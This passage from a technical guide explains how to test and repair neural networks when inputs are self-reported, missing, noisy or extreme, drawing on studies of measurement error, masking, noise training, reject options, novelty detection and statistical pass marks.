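A fairly small study can reveal a bias. The Spanish women understated their weight by 1.41 kilograms on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2.75 kilograms. With 100 pairs of reported and measured weights, the margin of error on the average would be about 0.54 kilograms, which is small enough to show the bias. Measuring how the error changes with the true value takes more pairs, because each weight group needs its own average.

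Volunteers aren't applying for a loan, so the test will miss errors that real applicants make because they want a particular output. To find those errors, a lender could take a random sample of completed applications and measure the values that the applicants estimated.

Sometimes the true value can be measured only much later. Software-cost models predict a project's effort partly from the size of the program, which nobody can count before the program exists. A firm can still pair estimates with measurements if it keeps the first estimate and counts the finished code. If effort is proportional to size to the power 1.1, a size estimate that is 30 per cent too low gives an effort about 32 per cent too low, so the manager needs to know whether the firm usually underestimates size.

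Step 5 matters because a small average error can change many decisions. The Spanish women's reported BMI averaged 26.59 and their measured BMI 27.83. The share who were obese was 19.8 per cent by reported BMI and 28.2 per cent by measured BMI. A rule that offered treatment to obese women based on reported BMI would therefore have missed at least 30 per cent of those who qualified.

When users estimate several inputs, the tester should replace them one at a time and then together, since their errors can cancel. *Discrepancies and potential impacts of self-reported versus measured height and weight* describes heart-scan patients who, on average, overstated their height by 1.1 centimetres and understated their weight by 1.6 kilograms. Doctors use both figures to calculate body surface area, which rises with height and weight. The errors nearly cancelled, giving an average area of 1.91 square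 metres instead of 1.92. In BMI, the same errors reinforce each other. For a person with the group's average measurements, they lower BMI from 29.1 to 28.1. A network can combine its inputs so that their errors cancel or reinforce each other, and a tester can't tell which will happen from the size of the input errors.

### Borrowing error figures from published studies

If a developer has no pairs, other people's pairs may help. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, set out a way to do this and applied it to a survival model, a statistical model of the time until an event, which here was the onset of diabetes. The developers of such a model may have measured BMI in a clinic, while its future users will calculate it from the height and weight they remember. The relation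 between the two is

reported BMI = ψ + θ × measured BMI + random error

where ψ (psi) is a constant shift and θ (theta) shows whether the error grows with the true value. Guided by published comparisons, the researchers let ψ vary between −1 and 0 and θ between 0.9 and 1, and gave the random error a standard deviation of up to 1.5. At the lower ends of the first two ranges, a true BMI of 30 becomes 26 on average, and a true BMI of 22 becomes 18.8. They then generated reported values for a clinical data set and ran the model on them.

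The model still ranked people by risk almost as well as before, but its average predicted risk became less accurate, and in extreme cases was about 1.5 times too high. This is surprising because understating BMI should normally lower a predicted risk of diabetes. Luijken and colleagues mention that the size of the effect depends on whether the software centres the model's weighted sum on the new data. Testers who run such a simulation should work out one or two cases by hand to check the direction of the effect.

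In *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012) simulated measurement error in another diabetes model. The model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability and so resembles a neural network with a single unit. When men understated their weight by 1.5 kilograms, their average predicted ten-year risk fell as expected, by 0.69 percentage points, in a population where about 9 per cent of men developed the disease. Even the largest biases reduced the area under the ROC curve by no more than about 0.01.

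Unbiased random error, by contrast, cut the area from 0.69 to 0.55 for men at its most severe. It also raised the average predicted risk by up to 0.99 points, although Rosella and colleagues had expected no change. The likely reason is that a logistic curve bends upwards at low risks, as x₂² does in the small network.

Figures taken from other studies may be wrong for the users in question. The table shows the average reported value minus the average measured value for three studies, including *Validity of Self-Reported Height and Weight in a Korean Population*.

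| People | Error in height | Error in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish women at breast screening | +1.92 cm | −1.41 kg |
| Heart-scan patients | +1.1 cm | −1.6 kg |
| Korean men | +0.41 cm | +0.12 kg |
| Korean women | +0.51 cm | +0.26 kg |

A developer who used the Spanish figures to test a Korean health app would shift the weights in the wrong direction, so a small paired study among the intended users is more useful than a precise figure from another country. Luijken and colleagues suggest such a study when the literature has no suitable figures, and note that it is probably less work than a full trial of the model.

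### Asking for a range

A form can also ask for the lowest and highest values that the user thinks plausible. Suppose x₁ = 1 and the user puts x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. The small network's output then lies between 1.25 and 3.25. The midpoint of the user's range, x₂ = 1, gives an output of 2.00, which is closer to the bottom of the output range than to the top.

Whether this range is too wide depends on the decision. If the user will act on any output above 1.2, every value in the range leads to the same action, and a measurement wouldn't change it. If the limit is 2, the decision changes at x₂ = 1. The software can then ask whether x₂ is above or below 1, which may be easier to answer than the original question. The 1987 expert system MACIE similarly stopped asking for inputs that couldn't change its conclusion.

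The tester should run the network at many points across the range, not only at its two ends, because the output can be lower or higher in between. For a range from −0.5 to 1, the ends give 1.25 and 2.00, but x₂ = 0 gives 1.00. With several estimated inputs, the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does with several missing inputs, so the tester may have to sample them. Some combinations may be impossible in practice, such as a very large flat with a tiny kitchen and no other rooms, and the tester can learn little from the network's output for them.

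The method depends on users giving honest ranges that are wide enough. If the developer can measure even a few dozen cases, the first thing to calculate is how often the measured value falls inside the user's range.

### A neural network that takes people's judgements

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested two-stage neural networks with uncertain human input. The first stage takes a photograph of a bird and gives a probability for each of many features, such as a blue wing. The second predicts the species from those probabilities. Users who disagree with the probabilities can replace them with their own estimates, which then become inputs to the second stage.

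Developers usually train such networks on features marked only as present or absent. In simulations, even slight uncertainty in the user's estimates made the corrections much less useful.

An existing collection of bird photographs records whether the people who labelled each feature were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. These words must be converted to numbers for the network, but nobody knows what number a given person meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values, and the choice sometimes changed the accuracy dramatically. The rule for converting words to numbers is therefore part of the system under test, just like the rule for filling in a missing value.

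The researchers then asked 89 people to each estimate probabilities for 28 groups of features in two photographs. On average, people underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Some of their answers corrected wrong classifications, while others made correct ones wrong.

The experiment can't show how much performance would drop in ordinary use. The networks had already misclassified about half of the photographs, so the set was harder than usual. The reference values were also averages for the species, so a person who was unsure about a hidden wing might have been right to be unsure. But the experiment does show that a human's correction can make a network's answer worse, which a developer who assumes users are always right would never test.

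### Inputs measured one way in development and another way in use

Entering an estimate where the developers used a measurement is one case of a wider problem, in which an input is obtained differently in use than in development. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020), in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, studied nine such changes in three sets of patient records. All the models were logistic regressions. The researchers built each model with one version of an input and tested it with another version from the same patients.

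Two of the changes resemble how people estimate values. In a model for ovarian cancer, doctors judge the blood flow in a tumour on a scale from 1 to 4, and the test imitated doctors who use only the two extremes. In a model for an inherited cancer risk, the test counted a patient's closest relatives with bowel cancer but left out more distant ones, whom the patient might easily forget.

Neither change reduced the area under the ROC curve by as much as 0.01, but both harmed *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. With the relatives left out, the true odds of carrying the mutation were about 1.5 times the predicted odds. With the cruder blood-flow scores, the predictions were too extreme. The calibration slope, which measures this and is 1 for good predictions, was 0.85. If a model has no other fault, a slope of 0.5 means that a predicted probability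 of 88 per cent should be about 73 per cent.

The largest change came from measuring a pregnancy hormone in urine instead of blood. The slope fell to 0.50 and the area fell by 0.08. But there were only 75 patients, and the uncertainty interval for the slope ran from 0.22 to 0.91.

A tester who reports only the area under the curve would miss the first two problems. This does no harm if the network only sorts patients into a queue. If a doctor reads the output as a probability, or operates on every patient whose output is above 10 per cent, the test needs a separate pass mark for calibration.

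In the same study, however, when the researchers both built and tested a model with the cruder version of an input, it usually did about as well as the original model. The loss came mainly from building a model with one version and testing it with the other.

### Whether to train on estimates

This suggests training the network on estimates if users will supply estimates. An earlier simulation with logistic regression supports this (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*). The table gives the results for a model with one input and purely random errors, averaged over several error sizes.

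| Errors in use, compared with development | Area in development | Area in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| The same | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Smaller | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

In the last row, better inputs improve the ranking of patients but worsen the calibration of the predicted probabilities. The model had learned to give its input little weight, so its predictions stayed too close to the average when the input became reliable.

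The small network allows the same comparison for squared error. Suppose estimates of x₂ have classical error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and training finds the best possible rule for its data.

| x₂ in training | x₂ in use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Measured | 0 |
| Measured | Estimated | 1.19 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 0.55 |
| Estimated | Measured | 0.27 |

Training on estimates cuts the error by more than half because the network learns to give less weight to unlikely reports. When x₁ = 1, x₂ averages 0.8, so a reported 2 is probably too high. The network trained on measurements treats the 2 as exact and returns 5.00, while the network trained on estimates returns 3.42. The drawback of training on estimates is an error of 0.27 for users who do measure.

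The gain from training on estimates depends on the type of error. Hyslop and Imbens show that using best estimates as inputs to a linear regression doesn't bias the fitted weights, so training on estimates has less to correct. By contrast, classical error with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce the slope for a single input like x₂ from 1 to 0.8.

Statistical methods can undo this flattening, which is useful for studying causes. But they can make predictions worse, because a corrected model is designed for true values and the users will still enter estimates. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) notes that researchers in this field have mostly avoided prediction, and that some who attempted it assumed that future inputs would be free of error.

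Training on estimates works only if future estimates resemble those in the training data. A common reason they differ is that the training estimates were collected after the outcome was known. Patients who have fallen ill, for example, may remember their past habits more exactly than healthy people do. In a simulation of this by Luijken and colleagues, the area under the curve fell from 0.73 in development to 0.71 in use, and the predictions in use were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.78.

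Estimates also vary from person to person. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a model's performance can vary with the experience of the clinician who judges a subjective input. A model may also generalize to new patients but not to new ways of measuring them, according to a study of intensive care, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026). Rewording a question on a form could have a similar effect, so the paired test needs repeating after such a change.

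Training on users' estimates is usually the better choice when the group of users is stable and will always estimate. The choice is less clear if some users will measure and others will guess, or if guesses are likely to change once people learn which inputs produce favorable outputs. A developer with enough pairs of estimated and measured values can train one network on the estimates and another on the measurements, then fill in the four rows of the last table with real cases. This requires records that keep both values. A firm that overwrites a customer's estimate with the surveyor's figure loses the pair.

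## Changing a network that fails the tests

If a network is less accurate when users guess its inputs, training it on estimated inputs can fix the problem. Other failures need different changes, and the pattern of the failure suggests which change to try first.

| What the test showed | What to try |
|---|---|
| One missing input ruins the output | A better fill-in rule |
| The error depends on why the input is missing | A missingness indicator |
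| Certain inputs often go missing together | Masking in training, or a separate network for that pattern |
| Small noise causes large errors | Noise added in training, or weight decay |
| Extreme values cause absurd answers | Range checks, bounded transformations or refusal to answer |

The easiest repair is to use a better rule for filling in missing inputs. Most other repairs require retraining, but this one leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't worsen the answers for complete cases. When x₂ was missing from every case with x₁ above 1, filling in the conditional mean instead of the overall mean cut the small network's error from 1.21 to 0.43, below the pass mark of 0.5.

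### Missingness indicators

A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. Without indicators, a network can't tell a 0 filled in for a missing value from a measured 0. *Pattern Classification with Missing Values using Multitask Learning* (García-Laencina, Sancho-Gómez and Figueiras-Vidal) gives the example of a record with the values 0.1, blank, −0.2, blank and 0.3, whose indicators are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

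The training records must include missing values. If every record is complete, the missing-value indicator is always 0 and its weights can't be learned. They may then keep their random starting values, in which case the first missing value in use will change the output by an arbitrary amount.

If x₂ is missing whenever it is above 1 and the software fills in 0, the small network, y = x₁ + x₂², has a mean squared error of 1.44. The missing values of x₂² average 2.53, so a network with an indicator for missing x₂ can learn to add 2.53 whenever x₂ is blank, which reduces the error to 0.43.

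The repair depends on x₂ continuing to go missing for the same reason. If x₂ later goes missing just as often but by chance, the missing values of x₂² average only 1.00, so adding 2.53 is too much. The repaired network then fails a test that the original passed, with an error of 0.69 compared with 0.48 for the network without an indicator.

### Masking inputs during training

Masking means deleting inputs on purpose while the network is learning:

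1. Take a complete training case.
2. Delete one or more inputs at random, preferably in the combinations that occur in use.
3. Fill the gaps with the rule that the software will use, and set the indicators if there are any.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer for the complete case.
5. Make new deletions the next time the case comes up.

When an input is masked in some training cases, the network learns to rely more on other inputs that carry similar information. One example uses the simpler rule y = x₁ + x₂, with the correlation still at 0.8, and masks x₂ in half of the training cases by replacing it with 0. These are the lowest errors that training can reach.

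| Training | Error with complete inputs | Error with x₂ missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Masking without an indicator | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Masking with an indicator | 0 | 0.36 |

Without an indicator, the network has to use the same weights whether x₂ is present or not. The best compromise raises the weight of x₁ from 1 to 1.59 and lowers the weight of x₂ from 1 to 0.53, which makes the answers for complete cases slightly wrong. With an indicator and a hidden layer, the network can use x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are present and 1.8 × x₁ when x₂ is missing.

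A developer can also train a separate network for each common pattern of missing inputs, for example one for patients with blood results and one for patients without. The developer can train the second network on all the complete records by leaving out the blood-test columns. For the original rule, y = x₁ + x₂², a network that receives only x₁ learns to return 2.00 at x₁ = 1, which is the conditional average from the missing-input formula. It learns this from the right answers, so nobody has to model the distribution of x₂.

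Training separate networks for different patterns of missing inputs is practical only for a few patterns, because ten inputs have 1,023 possible sets of missing values. A patient's prediction may also jump when blood results arrive and the software switches networks, even if the results are ordinary.

### Learning the fill-in value together with the answer

Bengio and Gingras, in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Missing or Asynchronous Data*, describe a network that fills its own gaps. A recurrent network has feedback links, which send results from later layers back to earlier ones. Here they run back to the inputs:

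1. Hold the known inputs at their measured values, and set each missing input to its mean.
2. Run the network. The feedback links produce a suggested value for each missing input.
3. Replace each missing input with 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the suggestion.
4. Repeat until the network has taken five steps.
5. Average the outputs of the steps, giving more weight to the later ones.

If a missing input starts at 0 and the suggestion is always 1, the input moves to 0.70, then 0.91, 0.97 and 0.99. Mixing in the old value helps keep the input from swinging back and forth.

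Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the output error, whether or not the fill-in values are accurate. So when x₁ = 1, the small network can learn to fill in 1 for x₂, which gives the best prediction, instead of 0.8, the best estimate of x₂.

Bengio and Gingras tested the design on 226 hearing-clinic records that had real gaps and fell into four classes. In each of ten trials, they trained on 200 records and tested on the other 26. A recurrent network with six hidden units misclassified 3.8 per cent of the test records on average, and one with three hidden units generalised best. The best ordinary network, which filled gaps with means, misclassified 13.8 per cent. That is about one error in 26 records for the recurrent network and three or four for the ordinary one. The records had no complete versions, so the experiment can't show how much the gaps reduced performance.

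They also tried the design on series whose inputs arrive at different intervals, such as daily prices and monthly statistics. It clearly beat a network that repeated the last known value. However, they had generated the data with another recurrent network that filled gaps through feedback links, which probably favoured their design.

García-Laencina and colleagues train one network to classify each case and to estimate its missing inputs. The estimates depend partly on the class, which is unknown for a new case. The software therefore tries each class, fills in the missing values estimated for that class, and keeps the class that best matches the network's output.

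They tested this on 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, randomly deleting values from both the training and test records. When no values are deleted, other methods misclassify about 3 to 4 per cent of these flowers.

| Measurements with 40 per cent of values missing | Test error |
|---|---|
| Sepal length and sepal width | 3.7% |
| Petal length only | 4.8% |
| Petal width only | 4.4% |
| Petal length and petal width | 11.1% |
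| All four | 16.7% |

Either petal measurement can largely replace the other, so the serious loss comes when both are missing. If a test shows this pattern, ensuring that one of the two measurements is always taken may be easier than redesigning the network. The iris experiment didn't compare this fill-in method with any other, so it doesn't show that this one is better. In a test on diabetes records, adding incomplete records to the training data reduced the error from 23.3 to 19.9 per cent. All the test records were complete, so the gain came from the additional training records.

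The 2025 and 2026 tests of missing inputs don't show which of these repairs is best. *Data Language Models* and *TIME* compared systems that differ in other ways besides how they handle missing inputs, and *MIRRAMS* tested its own training method. A developer can get a clearer answer by training the same network three times, first with a fill-in rule alone, then with indicators added, and then with masking added as well, and testing all three versions on the same degraded cases.

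### Estimating the error that a gap causes

A factory that controls a process with a neural network can't always wait for complete data. Some sensors report every minute, while a laboratory result may arrive once a day. Keeler, Hartman and Ferguson, in *Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data*, a patent first assigned to Pavilion Technologies, compare the resulting table to Swiss cheese. Their system fills the holes and also keeps track of how uncertain each filled value is. It has five parts:

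1. A preprocessor fills each gap, for example by drawing a line between neighbouring readings, and gives each filled value an uncertainty.
2. The main network makes its prediction from the filled data.
3. A second model estimates the expected error of that prediction.
4. A third model, the validity model, measures how much training data there was near the current input.
5. A decision step compares the expected error and the validity with thresholds set in advance. It may let the whole recommended change to the process go ahead, or only 50 per cent, 25 per cent or none of it.

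The third and fourth parts cover different reasons a prediction can be uncertain. The process may vary a lot under familiar conditions, or the conditions may be unlike those in the training data.

During training, the patent's method can run each case twice, first with the filled values and then with their uncertainties added. The difference between the two outputs estimates how much the input uncertainty affects the output, and cases with uncertain values count for less. For the small network at x₁ = 1 with x₂ missing, the fill-in value is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.6. The first run gives 1.64 and the second gives 1 + 1.4² = 2.96, a difference of 1.32. The actual root mean square error of the first answer is 1.14, so the estimate is rough but useful.

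Such a check can fail when several inputs are missing. If a network subtracts one missing input from another and their uncertainties are equal, adding the uncertainties to both leaves the output unchanged, even though the prediction may be badly wrong. Drawing random values for each missing input avoids this problem but takes more runs.

### How training with noise flattens a network

If small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the output, the network has steep slopes. A common remedy is to add fresh random noise to the inputs at every training step while leaving the right answers unchanged. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the effect of this remedy when the score is squared error and the noise is small. The argument for one input is as follows.

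Let y be the network's output for a training case and t the right answer. Let s be the slope of the output at that input, c its curvature, and e the random error, which has mean 0 and variance σ².

First, the error changes the output to approximately

y + s·e + ½c·e²

Second, subtract t and square the result. Leaving out powers of e above the second gives

(y − t)² + 2(y − t)s·e + s²e² + (y − t)c·e²

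Third, average over many random errors. Since e averages 0 and e² averages σ², this becomes

(y − t)² + σ²s² + σ²(y − t)c

Fourth, we can drop the last term. A flexible network with plenty of data brings its output close to the average right answer, so y − t averages almost zero for each input. What remains is multiplied by σ², which makes it too small to matter.

Training with noise therefore minimises

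squared error + σ² × slope²

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Each input adds its own term, so two inputs give σ₁²s₁² + σ₂²s₂², the same expression as in the first-order rule for output variance. In effect, the developer trains the network to minimise its original loss plus the output variance that the noise will cause.

### What this costs when the true function is steep

The penalty applies to every slope, including correct ones. Suppose the true rule is y = x and x has a variance of 1. If the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, training minimises (1 − s)² + 0.25s², where s is the network's slope. The minimum is at s = 0.8, below the true slope of 1. The table compares this network with the original.

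| Standard deviation of the noise in use | Error of the original network | Error after training with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The retrained network performs worse than the original whenever the noise in use is below about 0.33. If some readings have noise of 0.5 and the rest are perfect, retraining helps overall only if more than 44 per cent of the readings are noisy.

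If the true slope is 5, every error in the table is 25 times as large. The original network still has no error on perfect inputs, but the retrained network has an error of 1.00, which is above the pass mark of 0.5.

A network trained on noisy inputs learns a smoothed version of the true function, as Sarle (1997) explains in *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*. The smoothing distorts sudden jumps most. Suppose an alarm should switch from 0 to 1 when a pressure passes a limit, and the training pressures are spread evenly around that limit. After training with noise of 0.5, the best possible network returns only 0.69 instead of 1 at a true pressure 0.25 above the limit. The penalty changes the network most where the function is steep, which is where input noise causes the largest errors but also where an exact answer may matter most.

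Bishop and Sarle discuss training with noise mainly as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training cases. Sarle notes that a developer with more training cases needs less noise for that purpose. This advice doesn't apply when the inputs will be noisy in use. If the noise in use has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best slope in the example is 0.8 however many training cases there are.

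Weight decay has a similar effect without random draws. It adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, so a weight stays large only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. Sarle shows that in a linear model, weight decay is equivalent to training with noise. For 1,000 cases and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the equivalent constant is 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. In networks with hidden layers, the two methods match only when the noise is small relative to the curvature.

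Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, argues that for most practical applications developers should choose penalties of this general kind, called regularisation, over training with noise. One reason to prefer noise for a network that fails a noise test is that, unlike ordinary weight decay, it can treat reliable and unreliable inputs differently. A developer can add to each input the amount of noise measured for that input, so that training makes the network less sensitive to an unreliable blood-pressure reading and leaves its response to age alone.

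### Limiting extreme inputs

A bounded transformation compresses large values before they reach the network. Bengio and Gingras passed every input through a scaled hyperbolic tangent. For example, the software could replace x₂ with 3 × tanh(x₂/3), which lies between −3 and 3.

| x₂ as entered | After the transformation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 3.5 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 2.97 |
| −9999 | −3.00 |

At x₁ = 1, the small network now returns 9.83 for the mistyped 8 instead of 65. Unlike a range check that sets every value above 3 to 3, the transformation keeps a true 3.5 distinct from a true 4. But without retraining, it reduces the contribution of the true 3.5 from 12.25 to 6.10. Retraining can restore much of that contribution if the training data contain enough true extreme values. It can't make 9.83 a good answer for the mistyped value, so software that often receives such errors should sometimes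 return no answer.

### Refusing doubtful cases

A classifier that outputs probabilities can reject a case when its highest probability is too low. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, calls this the reject option. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software passes every case whose highest probability falls below it to a person or to a slower, more sophisticated system.

When a network refuses to answer some cases, its coverage, the share of cases that get an answer, falls, but its accuracy on the rest can rise. Suppose the network gives its chosen class a probability of 98 per cent in 500 of 1,000 cases, 85 per cent in 300 and 60 per cent in 200, and that these probabilities are right.

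| Threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 135 | 86.5% |
| 70% | 800 | 55 | 93.1% |
| 90% | 500 | 10 | 98.0% |

The 70 per cent threshold prevents 80 wrong answers and withholds 120 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the refused cases. If a specialist gets 95 per cent of them right, total errors fall from 135 to 65 with the lower threshold and to 35 with the higher one, but the higher threshold raises the specialist's workload from 200 cases to 500.

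The reject option relies on correct probabilities, and defective inputs can make them wrong. It would accept both the filled-in mean in Ahmad and Tresp's map and the misplaced decimal point in the small classifier, because each made the network nearly certain.

### Novelty detection

Novelty detection looks at the input instead of the output and flags cases unlike the training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treats unfamiliar inputs as an important source of errors once a network is in routine use. He relates the degree of novelty to the reliability of the output and demonstrates his procedure on a network that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying mixed fluids. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a thesis at the University of Kent, describes Bishop's approach as based on Parzen windows, which work like this:

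1. Place a small bell curve around every training case.
2. For a new input, add up the heights of all the curves at that point. The sum is high where training cases are dense.
3. Calculate this sum for a set of good held-out cases, and choose a threshold that, say, 1 per cent of them fall below.
4. Flag any new input whose sum is below the threshold.

The small network's inputs follow a known distribution, so the calculation can use that distribution instead of an estimate. The table shows how unusual several inputs are.

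| x₁ and x₂ | What the case is | Share of true cases at least as unusual | Flagged at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | An ordinary case | 61% | No |
| 1 and 2 | A typing error for 0.8 | 8% | No |
| 1 and 8 | A slipped decimal point | Practically 0 | Yes |
| 3 and 3.2 | A true rare case | 0.5% | Yes |

The detector catches the gross error but misses the plausible one, for which the network returns 5.00 instead of 1.64. It also flags a true case that this network would answer perfectly. Real networks often do worse on rare cases, so refusing them may be sensible, but users should know that they will have to handle these cases themselves.

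The threshold matters as much as the density estimate. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, tried to reduce the number of thresholds chosen by hand. They described normal data with a mixture of bell curves, added curves as needed during training, and kept the same threshold for new data. They applied the method to finding epileptic seizures in a medical recording, where the seizures are the novel data.

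### Rejecting inputs that belong to no class

Vasconcelos recounts a thought experiment by Smieja and Mühlenbein. A network reads handwritten digits from a drawing board, and a dog puts its paw on the board. The network should reject the mark, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that it will. Work from 1989 had already shown that a standard network can assign random patterns to a class with high confidence.

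The cause is saturation, which can give an input far from every training case as strong a response as a typical digit.

Network inversion finds such inputs. The tester freezes the weights, starts from a random image and chooses a target, such as a confident "8". The software then changes the image step by step until the network gives that answer. Vasconcelos used this on networks trained with printed and handwritten digits from British postal addresses, and calls the resulting images false digits.

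One repair, negative training, adds examples of rubbish, labelled as belonging to no class, to the training data. Vasconcelos considers it of limited practical use because it doesn't guarantee a boundary all the way round each real class. It also requires the developer to guess what kinds of rubbish will turn up.

In *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* (1995), Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset compared negative training with changes to the network itself. One version used bell-shaped units, and another added direct links from the inputs to the outputs. They also tested radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the input's distance from a central point.

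A bell-shaped unit can output 1 for a sum of 0, 0.73 for a sum of 0.8, and practically 0 for a sum of 8. If every unit's output is near 0, the software can treat the input as foreign. This check can miss very large inputs whose contributions cancel to produce a small sum. Units based on distance don't have this problem. This fits an earlier comparison on handwritten characters, cited in the thesis, in which radial basis function networks readily rejected random shapes that a standard network accepted.

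The thesis tests networks trained on digits by presenting them with letters, which are a more demanding test than random shapes. It records the share of digits recognised and the share of letters rejected. Both figures are necessary because a network that rejects every input would reject all the letters without recognising any digits.

### The retest

A repaired network is a new network, and its old test results no longer apply. The retest has four parts.

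A developer who tries ten repairs on the same degraded test set and keeps the best is partly choosing the luckiest. If all ten have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make unrelated errors, the best score on 200 cases will average about 84 per cent. Sarle recommends a third set of data, used neither for training nor for choosing between versions. Adding new random noise to the old records isn't enough, because those records influenced the choice.

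The retest should include defects that weren't used in training. A network trained with bell-curve noise should also be tested with a stuck sensor, and one trained with random masking should be tested with gaps that depend on the missing value. If the developer used random patterns for negative training, the retest needs foreign inputs of another kind, such as letters.

Training with noise can lower the score on clean cases, as it did in Gallant's lemonade experiment. Before the retest, the developer should decide how far that score may fall. If the new version can refuse cases, the developer should report the share of clean cases it refuses and include them in any comparison with the old version.

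**Defects that the old network handled well.** Masking x₂ without an indicator raised the weight of x₁ from 1 to 1.59, so noise in x₁ with a standard deviation of 0.5 now adds 0.63 to the mean squared error instead of 0.25. A developer who repeated only the missing-input test would see the error fall from 1.00 to 0.40 and miss that the network now fails the noise test for x₁.

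## From test scores to a probability of failure

After the retest, the developer has one score on clean inputs and several on degraded ones, and has to decide whether the drops are acceptable. This takes a pass mark and, because another test set would have given slightly different scores, a way to tell whether the network has met it. People who rely on the network also want to know how often it will be wrong in daily use, which depends on how often bad inputs arrive as well as on these scores.

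### Two measures and their thresholds

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes two main statistical measures of robustness, the performance drop and the share of targeted tests that the network fails. For a targeted test, the tester writes a rule that the output must obey when a known disturbance affects the input, applies the disturbance to many cases, and counts how many break the rule. Two of the standard's examples don't require the tester to know the right answers. One swaps neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and requires the output to stay the same. The other adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that the network doesn't become much less confident that the text is positive.

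The two measures can give different figures for the same results. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier runs on 1,000 cases, first clean and then degraded.

| | Right when degraded | Wrong when degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong when clean | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent, a performance drop of 4.0 points. But the answer changes in 80 cases, so the network fails a targeted test that requires an unchanged answer in 8.0 per cent of cases. The disturbance happened to correct 20 answers, which reduces the performance drop but counts as 20 more failures in the targeted test.

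ISO's requirement to set the threshold in advance applies to both measures. A developer who already knows that the drop is 4.0 points, and wants to release the network, can argue for a limit of 5 as easily as for a limit of 3. The developer could also choose whichever measure the network passes, since with a limit of 5 this network passes on the drop but fails on the share of changed answers. The tester should therefore also choose the measure, the defects and the number of cases in advance.

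### Whether the network has met the pass mark

The draft compares only the measured drop with the threshold, so a drop of 4.0 points meets a pass mark of 5. However, the true drop over all possible cases may be larger than the drop in these 1,000. A confidence interval shows by how much:

1. Give each case +1 if the network is right only on the clean version, −1 if it is right only on the degraded version, and 0 otherwise.
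2. The average of these values is (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.040, which is the performance drop.
3. The average of their squares is 80 / 1,000 = 0.080, so their variance is 0.080 − 0.040² = 0.0784.
4. The standard error of the average is √(0.0784 / 1,000) = 0.00885.
5. The 95 per cent interval is 0.040 ± 1.96 × 0.00885, or about 2.3 to 5.7 points.

A careful tester passes the network only if the whole interval lies below the pass mark, and fails it only if the whole interval lies above. Here the interval includes the pass mark of 5 points, so the result is undecided. The draft's simpler rule leaves out this uncertainty. With the same number of cases and a similar number of changed answers, a network whose true drop is 5.5 points would pass under that rule nearly 30 per cent of the time.

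Testing more cases can resolve this. If the drop stays at 4.0 points, testing about 3,000 cases would bring the upper end of the interval down to 5. The tester should choose the number of cases before testing, because adding cases until the result looks favourable gives a bad network many chances to pass.

Using the same cases twice makes the interval much narrower. If the tester had measured 90 per cent on 1,000 clean cases and 86 per cent on 1,000 different degraded ones, the interval would run from 1.2 to 6.8 points. According to the draft, testers more commonly use separate sets to measure a performance drop. Testers who can degrade a copy of the clean cases get a more precise estimate from the same number of cases.

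When the degradation is random, the tester may degrade each of the 1,000 cases five times. This gives 5,000 results but only 1,000 independent cases. The tester should first average the five results for each case, then calculate the interval from the 1,000 averages.

### Deriving a limit from the harm

A pass mark of 5 points needs justification. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start from the tolerable risk for the whole system and work back to the network. They use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

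Suppose a clinic accepts at most one harmful mistake in 10,000 patients. Harm occurs only if the network is wrong and the nurse who checks its answer doesn't notice. If she misses 5 per cent of the network's mistakes, the network can be wrong in at most 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.2 per cent of cases. If she misses 20 per cent, the limit falls to 0.05 per cent. The 20 per cent miss rate may be the realistic one for faulty records, because the nurse often reads the same record as the network and may be misled by the same typing error.

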